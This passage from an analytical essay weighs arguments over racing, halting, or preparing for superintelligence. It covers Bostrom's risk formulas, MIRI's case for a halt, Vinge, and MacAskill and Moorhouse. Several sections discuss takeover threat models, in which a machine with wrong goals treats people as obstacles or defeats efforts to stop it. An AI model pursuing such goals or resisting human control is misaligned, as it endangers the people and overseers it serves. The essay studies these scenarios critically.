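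Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), gives a fuller argument for haste. He expects a superintelligence to end disease and ageing, develop weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, and revive people whose bodies were frozen after death. His case for speed depends less on these benefits than on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive:

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take that gamble anyway.
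2. Advanced nanotechnology, used in war or terrorism, also threatens human survival.
3. A superintelligence that turned out well could protect people from nanotechnology.
4. People therefore face one gamble if superintelligence comes first and two if it comes second, so they should build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and superintelligence a 20 percent risk. If superintelligence comes first and eliminates the risk from nanotechnology, humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival. If it comes second, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent. But if the extra years of research halve the risk from superintelligence, the chance rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. So Bostrom's argument also requires that waiting would not make superintelligence much safer, though the phrase "with great care" suggests that it might.

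The argument also assumes that the machine can protect the whole world from weapons that other people build. An AI that could only cure diseases would not be enough. As of December 2026, superintelligence seemed likely to arrive before nanotechnology even if no one rushed to build it, but engineered diseases could replace nanotechnology in the argument.

Bostrom's more recent case for speed is about people who are already dying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day. If people now alive have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them L years, then launching it immediately raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below

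1 − 40/L

Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which is what someone would have if their risk of death always stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. The acceptable risk is then 97 percent. It would be 67 percent with Amodei's lifespan of 150, which would leave the average person about 120 more years, and 33 percent if medicine added only 20 years. A much weaker capability claim would therefore still justify a large gamble, provided that the treatments reached people in time.

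This is partly because the formula compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is often a few years, and in many cases he favors reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully. More importantly, the model counts only people who already exist. Bostrom notes that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply apparently by Bostrom says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered.

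The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* gives some support to both sides. In that model, a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even larger risk. That is worrying if the people who decide when to launch are thinking mainly of themselves.

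### It will come anyway

Vinge thought that the singularity will happen if it can, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument needs a weaker capability claim than the others, since rivals would have a reason to race even if the machine offered them only a modest advantage. Its last step is less secure, because a machine that kills its builders gives them no advantage. If all the competitors believed this would happen, they would have a common interest in stopping, but they would also need to be able to check on one another. At present they do not share that belief.

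Vinge argues that people have some choice in how the singularity unfolds, because they start the process and can set its initial conditions. He compares this to setting off an avalanche with a small push, and admits that nobody may know which push is the right one.

The group behind *AI 2027* now accepts about half of this. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and proposes a delay until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that even on this slower path, the economy would double roughly every year and only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

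### Halt it

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence, under a treaty that would monitor most high-performance AI chips. Their institute sets out the reasoning without a story in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025):

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals persistently, since long and difficult tasks require this.
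3. With present methods, developers will very probably give it the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because it would treat people as obstacles or use up what they need.
5. Governments must therefore halt its development.

MIRI supports the first premise with the example of the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. It supports the third with the example of evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar that now leads them to eat junk food. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

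The argument depends on a machine that could defeat people trying to stop it, not one that is merely very useful. It doesn't depend on nanotechnology in a week or Sable's plague. On the online forum LessWrong, a reviewer of their book shares much of its concern but expects that without real superintelligence "we can probably muddle through".

The speed of progress also matters. MIRI thinks many of the problems will first appear in a system already powerful enough to kill everyone, so developers will get only one try. Kraus replies that this assumes a sharp break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one that could take over. Without such a break, developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. They can also stop and test a model during training, which nobody could do with evolution.

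Views differ on whether a lower estimate of the risk would still justify a halt. Kraus says that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high. On Bostrom's formula, a 10 percent risk would be easy to accept if the only alternative were never to build superintelligence. These judgements differ mostly in whose lives they count and how long they assume the halt would last. Bostrom says that Yudkowsky and Soares do eventually want superintelligence, and that they suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

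### Prepare for it, or steer it

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude more modestly that institutions should prepare before rapid technological change begins. They compare their scenario of a century of such change in a decade to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

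MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should not prepare only for the problem of control and leave the rest to an obedient superintelligence. Some problems will arise before such a machine exists, they say, and some solutions will work only if people agree on them in advance. For example, countries may be willing to share power while nobody knows who will win, but the winner would have little reason to share it afterward.

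Their suggestions include spreading data centres across several democracies, removing rules that would keep governments from using advanced AI, and starting work on the rights of digital minds and on property claims in space. A weaker claim about capability would justify most of these. Even if research went only three times faster, governments would benefit from better advice and from preventing one group from controlling all the computers. If the stronger claims are wrong, property law for other planets can probably wait.

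The need to prepare was once also used to argue for speed. *Superintelligence* considers the idea that society won't take the danger seriously until a large research effort is under way. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments, sets out the argument that an early effort would start from more primitive technology and take longer to succeed, leaving more time to prepare. Such efforts now exist, so this can't justify haste today, whatever its merits in 2014.

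Amodei makes two arguments that depend on very different claims about capability. He thinks people should develop powerful AI, carefully, because it could relieve so much disease and poverty. That reason would hold even if medicine advanced only twice as fast and his century of progress took fifty years. He also wants democracies to gain a lead in AI and turn it into what he calls a "durable advantage". A small lead would not be enough for this, because rivals could catch up or retaliate. Amadori and colleagues observe that people who favour this plan rarely predict with confidence that the democracies will win, and argue instead that they should try because losing would be worse.

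### Ten steps at 90 percent

A scenario can make any of these arguments feel stronger than it is. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 percent chance of happening if all the earlier ones do. No single step looks doubtful, but the chance of the whole story is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Adding an eleventh step would lower the scenario's probability to 31 percent, even if the new detail made the story more vivid. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, once wrote that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

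Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the problem in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website. They write that a few choices are enough to make any particular path very unlikely, even if each choice is plausible. They reply that many paths lead to the same destination. If there were four independent routes to a takeover, each with a 35 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 82 percent.

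But the routes usually share some steps. If all four begin with the same five steps, those steps have a 59 percent chance of all happening, and adding more endings can't raise the total above that. With four endings, the total is about 57 percent. Hopeful scenarios have shared steps too. One drug can succeed where another fails, but almost all of Amodei's cures have to go through human trials.

In the case for a halt, the shared steps are roughly MIRI's first four premises. To put the probability of extinction through these steps above 90 percent, MIRI's leaders must be more than 97 percent sure of each premise on average, given the ones before it. A reader who gave each premise 80 percent would arrive at 41 percent, which is far from certain but still alarming. This arithmetic can also be misused, since anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each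 one too low a probability.

Even if a scenario is likely, a policy proposed in response may not work. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might do harm. For example, research could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended. These harms are scenarios too, and a supporter of a pause may fairly ask how likely each one is.

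### Describing what nobody can predict

Good wrote that the machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and in the same paper he estimated its economic value in keyneses. Vinge said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity. Yet both described some of what would happen. If nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do, it is hard to see how anyone can know that it will cure cancer or take over the world.

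Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with a chess program is meant to avoid this difficulty, since one can predict that the program will win without predicting its moves. But that prediction depends on knowing the program's goal, and nobody knows what goals a superintelligence would have. In the version of *The problem* (2025) posted on LessWrong, MIRI answers that this ignorance is no reason for optimism, because most of the goals such a machine could have would be very bad for people.

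That would settle the matter if developers picked a goal at random. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but language models seldom write gibberish, because training selects what they produce. MIRI could reply that training selects behaviour, which developers can see, and that many goals could produce the same good behaviour. So the prediction depends on how well training shapes goals, which counting the possible goals does little to show.

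*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of *Superintelligence*, notes that the danger Bostrom describes comes from a predictable rise in intelligence combined with unpredictable goals. The two are compatible, just as you can be confident that a stranger who inherits a billion pounds will have influence without knowing how they will use it. Bostrom adds that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, which would make some of the machine's behaviour predictable. This claim is weaker support for the details of a scenario, such as which resources the machine would take first.

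Vinge came to prefer several scenarios to one. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describes a series of "what if" cases, including one where the internet itself becomes intelligent and another where people enhance their own minds. Someone can prepare for several of these without believing that any one of them will happen. MacAskill and Moorhouse take a similar approach, which suits their purpose better than it would suit MIRI's, since few governments would ban an industry because of a scenario presented only as a possibility.

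### Good's date and Vinge's

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He was also sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, which took about twenty years longer. His description of the machine was much more accurate than his dates. He expected its neural network to do many calculations at once, learn by reinforcement and be good with language. He was less accurate in expecting tiny radio transmitters to connect its artificial neurons.

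In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The first prediction is hard to judge, because nobody can say when people had the means to create something that doesn't exist yet. The second was still plausible in December 2026. AI did not yet far exceed the best people in practically every field, but four years remained until the end of 2030, and several forecasters expected AI to overtake human AI researchers well before then.

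To his credit, Vinge had also named a sign that could have counted against his prediction. If the singularity were not coming, he expected hardware progress to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing hardware. By Thorstad's figures, capacity kept doubling about every two years until 2014.

However, it may be hard to say when his forecast comes true. In the 2005 talk, he described a "soft takeoff" that takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. The beginning was already in dispute in 2026, when the executives declared that the singularity had begun.

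Other predicted dates were less accurate. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He compares this to other failed predictions of catastrophe, from Malthus on population to the millennium bug, but adds that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. These failures are a good reason to distrust a writer's next date, but they are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do if someone built one.

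### Whose interests the stories serve

A company that sells AI can benefit when people believe that its product will soon outthink them, even if the belief frightens them. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna attack the industry's "hype" in *The AI Con* (2025), which Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* recommends. Amadori and colleagues quote, as an example, Anthropic's claim in a presentation for investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic was using the dominance doctrine to attract investment. So far the claim has been wrong about the leading companies, which remain close together.

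Commercial interest can't explain the whole literature. Good had no AI company, and MIRI wants to close the industry down. But MIRI is also a charity that warns of extinction and needs donors, and its leaders are selling a book. Bostrom writes that some people might want superintelligence sooner than is good for everyone else, for glory, profit or influence. Shariatmadari warns readers about their own motivated reasoning, since people may reject an argument because they would hate it to be true.

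A motive for making a claim does not make it false, as people usually answer, but it is a reason to check the claim more carefully, especially when outsiders can't see the evidence. Anthropic's investors could not test the prediction about its rivals when they read it, whereas anyone can check Amodei's arithmetic on cancer.

Critics also complain that the scenarios draw attention away from more immediate dangers. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) makes this argument about biotechnology. It treats designing a dangerous organism as a search problem, which specialised software far below superintelligence could help solve. One capable and determined person might then make superintelligence "completely irrelevant" by killing everyone before it is built. If worry about AI delayed work on this danger, that worry would itself threaten human survival. MacAskill and Moorhouse can largely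 accept the point, since they also list bioweapons among the things to prepare for. It is a stronger objection to anyone who treats control of AI as the only problem that matters.

Superintelligence scenarios may draw less attention away from the harms AI already causes than critics fear. Rules that let outsiders inspect AI systems could help with both present and future dangers. Kraus expects job losses, deepfake scams and chatbot companions to alarm the public before superintelligence arrives, and thinks this could lead governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will, because "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus replies that such a sweeping claim would need a book of its own.
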